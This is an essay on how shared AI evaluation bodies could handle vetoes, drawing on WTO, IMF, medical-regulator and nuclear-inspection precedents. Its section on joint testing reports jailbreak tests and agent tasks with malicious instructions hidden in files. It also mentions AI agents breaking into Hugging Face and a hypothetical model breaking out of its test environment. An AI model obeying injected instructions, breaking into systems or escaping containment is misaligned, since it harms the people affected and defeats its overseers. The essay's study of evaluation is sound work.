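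Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the head of the WTO, told reporters in autumn 2026 that an appeal now "goes into the void", but she also called it a myth that the system had stopped working. The Jakarta Post reports 55 new disputes as of October, despite the paralysis. To work around the empty seats, a group including China, Brazil and the EU set up an interim arrangement in 2020 under which an arbitrator hears appeals, but it covers only disputes between governments that have joined.

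The United States complains that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Whether or not the examples hold up, the complaint is serious for anyone designing a similar body. Under reverse consensus, the United States could not stop a ruling it considered wrong. In theory, members can correct a legal interpretation by a three-quarters vote, but they have not used that power. The United States could still veto appointments, and it used that veto against the whole system because it couldn't block a single ruling, which suggests that governments that lose one veto will probably look for another.

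The same document already lets either side in a dispute ask the WTO's director-general to choose a panel's members if the two sides can't agree on them within 20 days. Nobody has that power for the Appellate Body. The founders of an evaluation body could let a director stay in office until a successor arrives, or have an outside person fill any technical post that has been empty for 60 days. Without such a rule, a home state that has given up its veto over publication could still obstruct the body by waiting for the evaluators' contracts to run out.

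### Weighted votes

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, gives richer members more votes. Major decisions need 85% of the votes and most others need half, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025). The United States has 16.49%. The other 190 members have 83.51%, so they can't pass a major decision without it. No other single member has a veto. Lowering the threshold to 83% would end the American veto even if every member kept its current share of the votes.

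The IMF's latest attempt to raise money from its members shows that the person who votes for a government may not hold its veto. In December 2023, governors with 92.86% of the votes approved a 50% increase in members' quotas, the contributions that also determine their votes (IMF, 2023). The United States must have been in favour, since the other members together don't have that many votes. But each country then has to consent in writing, and the increase takes effect only once countries with 85% of the quotas have done so. By 29 October 2025, 132 countries with 72.78% of the quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), but the United States had not.

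The American government needs approval from Congress for the IMF quota increase. Two treasury secretaries have supported it, but Congress left it out of a spending bill in March 2026, and some Republicans think the deal favours China, according to the journalists Lawder and Shalal. In October 2026 the Treasury was still working to get approval, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*. A five-year struggle between the administration and Congress delayed an earlier reform, agreed in 2010, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*. A president who signs up to an AI testing regime may likewise be unable to carry out the commitment if it requires a new law.

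The same deal also shrinks a separate set of credit lines that 40 lenders provide to the IMF, and its opt-out for these lenders doesn't remove the veto. If a lender hasn't consented by the deadline, the change to its own credit line lapses and the others go ahead, but only once lenders with 90% of the total have consented. A lender with more than 10% of the total can therefore still block the change for everyone. At the end of October 2025, the 38 lenders that had consented held 83.90%, which was below the threshold.

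The IMF has kept lending in the meantime. The old quotas still apply, most of its temporary loans from members have been extended, and its staff described it as adequately resourced. Its executive board can also extend the deadline by a simple majority of the votes cast, so the United States can't block the increase by letting the deadline pass. Because the IMF can operate without the increase, the veto is much less damaging than the one at the WTO.

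A veto can also affect decisions when nobody uses it. Under pressure from the Trump administration, the IMF scaled back its work on climate and gender, according to GZERO Media. It is hard to tell how much the veto mattered, since the United States is also the largest contributor and could leave. An evaluation body that depended on one country for votes, money and models would be open to pressure through all three.

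### Time limits

Many steps in a WTO dispute have a deadline. If a government doesn't reply to a request for talks within ten days, the government that made the request can ask for a panel right away. If the talks take place but fail, it can ask for one after 60 days. The accused government can slow the case down, but it can't stop a panel by doing nothing. The deadlines can be extended when both sides want more time. In November 2026, China and Türkiye asked for another delay in considering a panel report from July, and the other members agreed.

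In an evaluation body, the home state might get 21 days to object in writing to particular details of a report, after which the staff would publish it, so the state could delay the report but not block it. A three-week delay hardly matters in a trade dispute, which should take nine months to a year under WTO rules, but it matters a good deal if the developer plans to release the model in two weeks. The objection period would have to end before the release, which requires the developer to hand over the model early enough.

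### Approval by k of n, with something to fall back on

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) offers the most detailed design for working with vetoes. It describes AI chips with an extra processor that checks or enforces agreed rules about what the chip may do. Someone must be able to change these rules as AI develops. In the basic version, a small set of major states or blocs, called approvers, each hold a cryptographic key. Any change needs all their signatures, so each approver has a veto.

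When every approver has a veto, a new restriction needs the consent of the approver least worried about risk. The whole system therefore ends up as tolerant of risk as its most tolerant member, and the more approvers there are, the more tolerant that member is likely to be.

The alternative is to let k out of n members approve a change. Blocking it then takes n − k + 1 votes (Aarne and Petrie put it at n − k, which is one too few). With the earlier numbers, ten members who each agree with probability 0.95 reach unanimity 60% of the time, while at least nine agree 91% of the time and at least eight agree 99% of the time. Requiring nine votes instead of ten therefore removes most of the difficulty if members object independently, but it also lets nine members outvote the tenth. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto because the others could write rules that slow down one country's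 chips or force it to share its technology. States might accept being outvoted if they didn't know which of them would be on the losing side, but in AI testing the home states of the leading developers know this quite well.

The proposal deals with deadlock by giving each set of rules an expiry date, for example after three months, when the chip locks unless it gets an update. One approver could then refuse to sign an update until the others met its demands. To prevent this, a majority of approvers can extend the existing rules, but changing the rules requires all of them to agree. Very small groups are still vulnerable. With three approvers, an extension needs two, so any two can refuse it and make demands of the third.

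If the rules expire, the chip could fall back on a stricter baseline that still allows ordinary uses but blocks the development of new frontier systems. Aarne and Petrie think states would find it easier to give up their vetoes if the fallback were bearable, but that major states would probably refuse to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely. They also think the baseline would be very hard to build into early versions of the chips.

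An evaluation body could copy the voting rules without the hardware. Suppose its list of dangers expires every year, eight of its ten members can adopt a new list, and five can extend the old one. If neither vote passes, the staff test for a short list of dangers written into the founding agreement. A government that blocks a new list would then leave the staff with an outdated one, but they would still have dangers to test for.

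### Findings and consequences

People who want a shared body often claim that governments can keep a veto over what happens after a test but not over its result. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. A shared evaluation body exists to tell its members things about a model that they couldn't reliably find out alone.
2. Most members have no other source as good, because they have no developer and no access to the model.
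3. A government with a veto over findings will use it mainly against those that hurt its own developer.
4. The other members therefore miss the bad findings, which they most needed.
5. So a veto over findings defeats the purpose of the body.
6. A veto over joint consequences leaves the findings in everyone's hands.
7. Each government can use them under its own powers, for example by refusing to buy the model or by warning its banks.
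8. So the body still serves its purpose when a member vetoes joint consequences.

By this reasoning, a veto over starting a test is even worse than a veto over publication, because a blocked test produces no result that anyone could leak or publish later.

The seventh step is weaker than it looks, because a government can keep a model out of its own ministries but can't block an attack by someone running the model abroad. Barbados needs the home state to act against that danger, and a veto over consequences can prevent a joint demand that it do so. Barbados could still use the finding to decide which of its systems to repair first. The argument therefore shows that the evaluation survives, but it doesn't show that people are safe.

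The fifth step is too strong. If a body tests 100 models, 20 of them are hazardous, and home states veto the findings on 14 of the hazardous ones, the members still learn about six. If the home states would have refused to take part without a veto, the members would have learned about none. A veto over findings could be worth accepting in exchange for access, provided that nobody treats the absence of a bad report as evidence that a model is safe.

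Keeping joint consequences optional also gives governments less reason to fight over who runs the tests, because a bad result won't automatically trigger a ban. At the WTO, where a final ruling can lead to retaliation that the loser can't veto, the United States blocked appointments to the body that hears appeals.

### Does silence reveal the bad news?

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers published in 1981, gave a reason to doubt the fourth step. Both considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it, and buyers who know that the seller knows. Suppose that three states each host one model, and that in 50 runs each the models break into a forbidden server 5, 20 and 35 times. If no state publishes, outsiders assume the average of 20 for each model. The state with 5 does better by publishing. Outsiders then assume an average of 27.5 for the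 other two, so the state with 20 publishes as well. Only the state with 35 has not published, and outsiders can work out why. On this view a veto over findings achieves very little, because outsiders can infer the result it was meant to hide.

The reasoning depends on good results coming out. Take the same 100 models, of which 20 are hazardous and 14 of those have a vetoed finding. What an outsider should conclude from silence depends on how many of the 80 good findings home states veto as well:

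| Share of good findings vetoed | Models without a report | Hazardous models among them | Chance that a silent case is hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 5% | 18 | 14 | 78% |
| 50% | 54 | 14 | 26% |
| 70% | 70 | 14 | 20% |

In the second row, Grossman and Milgrom are largely right. An outsider who hears nothing can be fairly confident that something is wrong, and a cautious government could refuse any model without a report. In the third row, silence raises the estimate from 20% to 26%, which is hardly enough to justify refusing a model. In the last row, silence carries no information. Every row has 14 buried hazards.

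A home state that wanted to hide bad results would have to hide many good ones too. This would be difficult to do case by case, because its companies want to advertise their good results. Routine secrecy avoids that difficulty. When every report is confidential unless the home state releases it, or when a broad clause covers anything commercially sensitive, good and bad findings are both withheld and nobody has to explain why. Such a clause hides bad results just as effectively even if it was adopted in good faith. The Paris Declaration, whose signatories agreed to publish their "non-sensitive" findings, could allow this, depending on who decides what is sensitive.

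To infer anything from a missing report, outsiders also have to know that a test took place. Suppose that home states veto only 5% of good findings, but the body tests only half of the 100 models and keeps the list secret. Of the 50 untested models, 10 are hazardous. Of the 50 tested models, nine have no report, and seven of those are hazardous. An outsider therefore sees 59 models without a report, of which 17 are hazardous. The chance that a model without a report is hazardous is 29%, compared with 78% for a model known to have been tested. Keeping the list secret helps a home state almost as much as vetoing half the good findings.

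Even a confident guess that a hazard exists is a poor substitute for the report, because it doesn't identify what to fix. A bank that knows there is a 78% chance of some hazard still doesn't know whether to repair its payment system or retrain its staff.

If governments insist on a veto over publication, they can at least make its use visible. The staff could announce each test when it begins and publish the result on a fixed date by default. Under WTO rules, members who object to a panel's report must give written reasons ten days before the meeting that considers it, and an evaluation body could require the same from a government that wants to withhold a finding. The veto could also be limited to details that would help an attacker, so that the body could still publish the number of failures while withholding the method of attack. The public would then know which model had been tested and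 which government had blocked the result.

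## Joint tests with separate national decisions

Governments want a veto over joint decisions because those decisions could bind them. If several authorities share the work of testing a product but each makes its own decision, none can bind the others, so none needs a veto. Regulators of cancer medicines and medical devices have worked roughly this way for years. The national AI institutes share less, and so far they mostly share methods.

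### The Network

The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it, dropping the word "safety", and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain describes the coordinator's job as helping to shape the work, a much weaker role than directing it.

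The United States is a member even though President Trump dislikes international oversight. In September 2026 he called international control of AI a "globalist scheme", according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives the institute's reasons for taking part. The institute wants to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and it promises to keep advocating for American interests. These reasons don't clash with Trump's objection, because the Network doesn't control anything. It probably also helps that, as NIST points out, the members' consensus resembles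 the institute's own draft guidance.

The members published that consensus in February 2026. The British member, the AI Security Institute (AISI), lists eight points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, state how uncertain the results are, and check more than one language. The members also listed five questions that they hadn't settled:

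- whether a test should start from a theory of how the model could cause harm
- what to test first when money is short
- which information to share and which to hold back
- how much freedom a report template should leave
- how to test a whole system and not only the model inside it

The question about information bears directly on vetoes over publication. Canada's institute answered it in July by arguing for as much openness as possible. The institute would withhold only details such as test questions about weapons or cyberattacks and methods for getting past safeguards. This would work much like a veto limited to details that would help an attacker.

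Also in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul, the members completed their first best-practice document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is a manual for outside evaluators who run ready-made tests that software can grade. It mostly covers capability, and it excludes tests of safeguards, agents and how a model tends to behave, as well as the interpretation of results. It offers little help with an incident from the same month, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The members plan to cover agents next.

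### What happened when several institutes tested the same model

The institutes have run three joint exercises, each focused more on testing methods than on the models. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model with published weights. One test was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it write out its reasoning before answering. Even so, Singapore's first score was 89.9% and the American score was 96.4%, so Singapore had counted nearly three times as many wrong answers.

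The teams exchanged code and logs to find out why their scores differed. They had used different rules for extracting the final answer from the model's text and different limits on how much it could write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2% and Britain's was 94.8%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the scores differed although nobody had made a mistake:

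| Institute | How it instructed the model | Score (F1, out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Detailed instructions, written reasoning | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 |

The American team had spent extra time on instructions to bring out the model's best performance. If regulators required a score of 80, this model would pass in Washington and fail in London and Singapore. This is more worrying when the test measures a dangerous skill, because a tester who makes less effort gets a lower score and the model looks safer. To address this, the best-practice document requires everyone to use the same scoring but lets evaluators adapt their instructions to a model to find out the most it can do.

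The next exercise, from February 2025, tested models in ten languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names Singapore, Japan and Britain as the exercise's leaders. Singapore tested two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in all ten languages. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan the Japanese ones. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy, violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). Another model graded the responses, and then people from the institutes regraded them.

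*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders found one model's responses acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Responses tended to be slightly worse in other languages than in English. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks, where at least one scored only about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

The human graders disagreed with the grading model on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. In a typical disagreement, the tested model had given a warning and then helped anyway. For example, when asked about running a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair, it explained what the test needs and recommended legal advice. The grading model rated this response acceptable, but the human grader did not. An institute without speakers of the language would have had only the grading model's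 ratings, so even members with no frontier developer could contribute language skills.

Canada's institute, which graded the Cantonese responses, found that one prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada in 2016. Better grading can't solve this problem, because a response that is harmful in one country may be lawful in another. That is a good reason to share the responses and leave the verdict to each country.

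In July 2025 the members published the results of a joint exercise testing AI agents. Britain led the part on hacking. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of personal information, giving two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, and others were harmless but had a malicious instruction hidden in a file. An agent passed if it refused the crime or ignored the hidden instruction. Averaged over the languages, the better agent passed about 46% of the time and the other about 23% (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). France tried another model and different instructions for the grading model, while Korea varied the model's size and its temperature, which controls how random its output is.

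If the 156 tasks are independent, chance alone can move a pass rate near 46% by about 8 points in either direction. The gap between the two agents is much larger than that, but many of the differences between languages aren't. Seah and colleagues also warn against drawing firm conclusions from a sample of this size.

For the hacking part, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two models, labelled E and F, on two sets of practice break-ins. Each model got ten attempts per task. Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 57% of the tasks in the easier set, and model E did so on 49%. Results like these depend heavily on how the tester counts. If a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts at a task, a team that allows one attempt will usually record a failure, while a team that allows ten and counts any success will record a success 97% of the time.

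The practice machines also had faults, which the models ran into on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, according to UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*. The scores may therefore be too low. The summary contradicts the full report on one finding. Seah and colleagues write in the full report that a higher temperature made model E worse and hardly affected model F, but the summary swaps the two models. An evaluator who relied on the summary could choose the wrong setting for both. The mistake is easy to find because the members also published the full report.

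### What the Network cannot do

Anyone could download the models that the members named in these exercises. An institute can test such a model without asking the developer or the developer's home state, so the exercises never reached the point at which a home state might object. The agent exercise also included a closed model, whose weights the developer does not release, but the report does not name it or state the terms of access. Customer access would have been enough for the tests described.

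The members also avoided embarrassing any developer. They named the two models in the language exercise but didn't say which scored 85.1% and which scored 73.7%. In the agent exercise, they used letters instead of names. This probably made it easier to agree on publication. But a ministry in Nairobi that wants to buy the safer agent learns only that one agent is twice as likely to pass as another, not which agent it is.

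Each institute relies on its own relations with developers for access to the newest closed models. Britain's institute gets models before release under voluntary agreements. In September 2026 it wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the Mythos 5.1 model. Press reports the same month said that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he added that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

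If those reports are right, the American government could delay a test in London without a formal veto, by speaking to the developers. The other members of the Network had no means of overruling it, since they can't order a developer to give access to a model. Nothing they have published obliges one member to accept another's results or act on them. Keeping national decisions separate removes the need for a veto over those decisions, but it doesn't reduce a home government's control over access to its developers' models.

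Some members want to accept more of each other's work. In October 2026 Britain and Canada announced that they would develop compatible security standards "to enable recognition" and explore coordinated evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. Under mutual recognition, authorities accept tests done under each other's supervision. This saves more work than a joint exercise but requires more trust, as three older arrangements show.

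### Three arrangements outside AI

Project Orbis covers cancer medicines, the Medical Device Single Audit Program covers factories and companies that make medical devices, and the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement covers the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. They differ mainly in what one country accepts from another:

| | Project Orbis | Single audit programme | Common Criteria |
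| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests | The company runs the trials, and regulators review the data together | Private auditors inspect the manufacturer | Licensed laboratories test the product, and a national body checks their work |
| Who pays | The company pays each regulator's usual fees | The manufacturer pays the auditor | Usually the company that sells the product |
| What crosses the border | Analyses and questions | An audit report | A certificate |
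| Who decides | Each regulator, on every medicine | Each regulator, on what to do about the report | One country on the certificate, then each country on how to use it |

**Project Orbis.** The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, started Orbis in May 2019 with Australia and Canada. By 2021 Brazil, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Britain had joined. A joint review goes like this:

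1. The FDA and the company agree on a suitable application, usually for a medicine that looks like a real improvement.
2. The company applies to the regulators that want to take part. In the standard version it files with all of them within about a month.
3. The regulators exchange their analyses under confidentiality agreements, discuss the medicine in joint calls and put questions to the company.
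4. Each regulator approves or refuses the medicine under its own law, on its own date.

A regulator with few staff can choose a looser version, in which the FDA shares its finished review after making its decision. In September 2019 the American, Australian and Canadian regulators announced their first joint result, the approval of a two-drug combination for a cancer of the womb.

FDA staff described the program's first year in *Project Orbis: Global Collaborative Review Program* (de Claro and colleagues, 2020). Companies filed 60 applications for 16 projects, and the regulators had granted 38 approvals by the time of the count. The median time from application to approval was 4.2 months at the FDA and 4.4 months at the other regulators. Both are shorter than Canada's targets for a new medicine, which are 300 days ordinarily and 180 days for a priority review. Not all of this speed is due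 to Orbis, because the FDA had picked promising medicines that regulators might have hurried through anyway.

Orbis may save more time before the review than during it. Companies often apply in smaller markets long after applying in the United States, but in Orbis the median gap was 0.6 months. An AI developer might likewise give a small country's institute a model much earlier if the request came with one from the United States.

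The figures are less informative about disagreement. The 22 applications without an approval may still have been under review, so they can't be counted as refusals. Even when regulators agree on a medicine, patients' access to it can differ. In England, for example, a separate body decides whether the health service will pay for it.

Orbis comes closest to letting each member decide without affecting the others, since a refusal in Australia doesn't stop approval in Canada. But the FDA coordinates the selection of medicines, so it can decide what the others can review jointly. They can still review any other medicine by themselves, because a company that wants to sell in Australia, for example, must give the Australian regulator its data. Most AI institutes have no law that requires companies to give them data before releasing a model.

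**The Medical Device Single Audit Program.** Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States each require makers of medical devices to control the quality of their production. A company that sold in all five countries could face five separate inspections, which covered much of the same ground. After a trial that began in 2014, the five regulators agreed to use one audit instead:

1. The regulators approve private auditing organisations and keep checking on them, partly by going along to watch audits.
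2. The manufacturer chooses one of these organisations and pays it.
3. The auditors work through a common list based on an international quality standard, plus the special rules of each country where the manufacturer sells.
4. They grade each fault from 1 to 5. If they find a very serious fault, several serious ones, or signs of fraud or danger to the public, they must alert the regulators within five working days.
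5. The regulators get the report, and each one decides what to do about it. The auditors return every year, with a full new audit every third year.

The regulators use the same report differently. Since 2019 Canada has required it from makers of all but the lowest-risk devices. The FDA accepts it in place of a routine inspection, but still sends its own inspectors when it suspects a problem or when a high-risk device needs approval. Australia considers it alongside other evidence.

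The saving is plausible but has rarely been measured well. A manufacturer that sells in five countries gets one audit instead of several. One that sells only in Canada gains much less, and small firms complained about the cost when Canada made the audit compulsory. Regulators can spend their inspectors' time on the companies that worry them.

AI testers could copy the alert in the fourth step quite easily. An evaluator that finds a model breaking out of its test environment would have to inform every member within days, without asking their permission. A home state could still argue about the final report, but the other members would already know about the danger.

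**The Common Criteria.** Governments that buy a firewall want to know that it resists attack, and a thorough examination is slow. In 2006 the American Government Accountability Office reported that evaluations could take up to about two years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Five countries, including the United States and Britain, had agreed in 1998 to accept each other's certificates so that companies wouldn't have to repeat all this in every market. By the early 2020s the arrangement had around 30 members. It works as follows:

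1. The company chooses a member country that issues certificates, and a laboratory licensed there.
2. The laboratory examines the product against a published standard.
3. The country's certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.
4. The other members treat the certificate as if they had issued it themselves, up to a stated level.

The levels run from 1 to 7 and describe how thorough the examination was, not how secure the product is. Members originally recognised certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they lowered the limit to level 2, but kept it at level 4 where the laboratory had used detailed requirements that members had worked out together for that type of product. Members had found it hard to tell whether two laboratories meant the same thing by level 4, and the AI institutes had a similar problem when they compared their reading scores. A group of European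 countries with longer experience of working together has recognised higher levels for smart cards and similar devices.

A member can refuse to recognise a certificate if recognition would conflict with its law, or if the member wants to use the product with classified information. This national-security exclusion works like an ordinary opt-out, because a refusal applies only to the member that makes it. If France refuses a certified firewall for its defence ministry, Japan can still buy the firewall and read the report that supports the certificate.

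Members have diverged in practice. The United States buys products for its national-security systems only if laboratories have tested them against requirements approved by the American certification body. A foreign certificate issued on any other basis is formally valid in the United States but of little use to a company that wants to sell to the Pentagon. The company avoids a second examination only where both countries want the same things examined.

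About half of the members of the Common Criteria arrangement have no certification scheme of their own, but they accept the other members' certificates and have a seat on the managing committee. A country like Barbados could join an AI arrangement on these terms. However, Common Criteria certificates cover products, whereas some proposals for AI would certify whole states.

### Shopping for the most lenient tester

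If a certificate from any member is valid everywhere, a developer will be tempted to go to the member that asks the fewest questions. Other testers may then relax their own standards to keep their customers, and a country with strict rules has to accept products it would have rejected. The security engineer Ross Anderson made this complaint about the Common Criteria in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), arguing that because the company pays for the evaluation, it looks for the laboratory that will evaluate its product least strictly.

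A company's incentive to seek a lenient assessor depends on whether other countries accept the result. In Project Orbis a company gains nothing by finding a lenient regulator, because each approval applies in only one country. In the single audit programme a company benefits somewhat from a lenient auditor, but five regulators read the report and can send their own inspectors. The incentive is strongest under the Common Criteria, because the company chooses both the country and the laboratory, and other countries recognise the certificate.

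A developer can get a misleadingly clean report even when every laboratory is honest and does good work. If each laboratory has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, and their mistakes are independent, a developer that tries five laboratories has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting at least one clean report, which it can then show alone. Announcing each test in advance would also help here, because everyone could see that the developer had left out four reports. The American, British and Singaporean institutes discussed advance registration after their first exercise, but they wanted it so that they could agree on methods before seeing results.

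There is some evidence that lenient certifiers attract bad customers. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. Honest sites had less need of the seal. But a strict tester can also attract customers if buyers know that it is strict, because a developer with a safe model would want a report that people believe. This works only if the report names the tester and describes the test, which a bare certificate does not do.

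**Peer assessment.** Under the Common Criteria, experts from other members examine each certification body about every five years and follow some of its work in detail. The EU introduced similar checks for medical devices after a scandal in which a French company filled breast implants with industrial silicone while holding an EU-wide certificate from a German certifier. The company had deceived its auditors, so the case doesn't prove that it had picked a lenient certifier. From 2013, teams from the European Commission and several countries inspected certifiers jointly, and within a few years the number of certifiers fell from about 80 to about 60.

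In peer assessment, ten institutes that need each other's goodwill may be reluctant to fail one another. A blind trial would leave less room for leniency. The members could plant a weakness in a model, give that model to every laboratory, and publish which laboratories found the weakness. The 2024 exercise worked a little like this by accident, since the difference in maths scores led the teams to a fault in the testing that Singapore might not have noticed alone.

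**Ceilings.** A limit on what members recognise reduces the damage if one tester is careless. Common Criteria members set the limit by how thorough an evaluation is, and they lowered it when they lost confidence in the higher levels. For AI, a sensible limit is the point at which other members can no longer check the work. If a Korean laboratory has run a published test on a model that anyone can download, Canada can accept the result and cheaply rerun a sample of it. If the laboratory has tested the safeguards of an unreleased model inside a developer's offices, Canada has nothing to rerun. It would have to accept the laboratory's word or ask for a place on the testing team, as regulators in the single audit programme do when they observe audits.

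## Treaty inspection: the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies

Inspectors from two treaty organisations, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), can enter foreign plants because governments promised in advance to let them in. An AI institute, by contrast, has to ask for a place on another country's testing team. The IAEA checks that states without nuclear weapons use their uranium and plutonium only for peaceful purposes, and the OPCW checks that states keep to a ban on chemical weapons. Both can report findings that the inspected state dislikes, but neither can enter a building by force.

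### How the nuclear agency inspects

Nearly every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. It recognises the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain as nuclear powers. All other members must sign a safeguards agreement that opens their nuclear programme to the IAEA, while these five choose which of their sites to offer for inspection.

The state first declares its nuclear facilities, their design and how much nuclear material each one holds. Inspectors then check the accounts. The opening stock, plus what came in, minus what went out, should equal what is there now. They weigh containers, take samples, and leave seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. On a routine inspection, they can go only to agreed points in the plant and see only the relevant records.

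Under the IAEA's standard agreement, the agency needs a state's consent to each inspector and must propose someone else if the state objects. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the director-general can take the matter to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The rule protects a state against spies, but it also lets the state remove inspectors who know its programme well. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several inspectors, who made up about a third of the agency's most experienced group there.

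If the agency can't do its job with the information it has, it can ask for a special inspection, which may include places the state never declared. The state still has to agree to the visit, although the Board can demand access it considers "essential and urgent". The agency has hardly used this power. Romania invited a special inspection in 1992, after its communist government had fallen, and North Korea refused one in 1993.

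After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found a large secret weapons programme in Iraq that yearly visits to declared sites had almost entirely missed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which states can choose to sign. A state that signs declares much more, including uranium mines and some research, and admits inspectors at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. The protocol bars inspectors from using this access to check everything "mechanistically or systematically", as quoted in *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, a training course from PNNL, an American government laboratory.

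The protocol also provides for managed access, which means inspection under limits that protect secrets but still let inspectors find out what they need to know. For example, a company can cover a machine as long as inspectors can still establish that nobody is enriching uranium in the room.

The American government explained its version of the protocol to the Senate in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002). The United States accepted the whole standard text but added a national-security exclusion, a clause that lets a state withhold sites, systems or information on security grounds. The exclusion covers activities of "direct national security significance" and anything associated with them, and the American government decides when it applies. Other states lost little by this, since they already knew that the United States had nuclear weapons and did not need inspections to find out.

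### Two states that refused

North Korea declared in 1992 that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium, all at one time. The agency's samples suggested that it had extracted plutonium several times and probably had more than it declared. Inspectors asked to see two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from the extraction, and in February 1993 the agency formally requested a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the agency's Board found it in non-compliance by 28 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions, and reported it to the UN Security Council.

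China, one of the five permanent Council members with a veto, opposed sanctions. In May the Council adopted a resolution that only called on North Korea to comply, and China let it pass by abstaining. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect, but it never allowed the special inspection. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had caught the false declaration within about a year, so the system failed where it depended on the Council.

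Iran restricted inspectors more gradually. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). On 12 June 2025 the agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed for years to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, the United States joined the attacks, and the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, which insisted that a state can't suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

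In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed on procedures for inspectors to return. Iran cancelled them on 20 November, the day the Board adopted another resolution on its programme. In February 2026 it told the agency that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". Iran was in effect claiming the same security exclusion as the United States, although its own agreement has no clause allowing one.

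By late February, Iran had admitted inspectors at least once to each facility that the 2025 attacks had spared, except for a power plant under construction, Newsday reported. The United States and Israel resumed their attacks on 28 February. In early June, inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant, but in that reporting period they saw none of the other facilities among the 22 Iran had declared.

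Before the bombing, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. In June 2026 the agency could no longer give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's stockpile. It also did not know the location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on the day the bombing began, and in November 2026 they still had not seen it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

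Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that the attacks had made safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible". The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied in a joint statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (UK government, 2026), that the agency saw no technical or safety reason to stay away. Iran may also fear that an accurate record of where its uranium is would help someone plan another attack. That fear is reasonable, and it would explain why Iran has provided neither written reports nor access. But outsiders can't tell whether Iran is acting on that fear or trying to hide the uranium.

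### A vote in Vienna and a veto in New York

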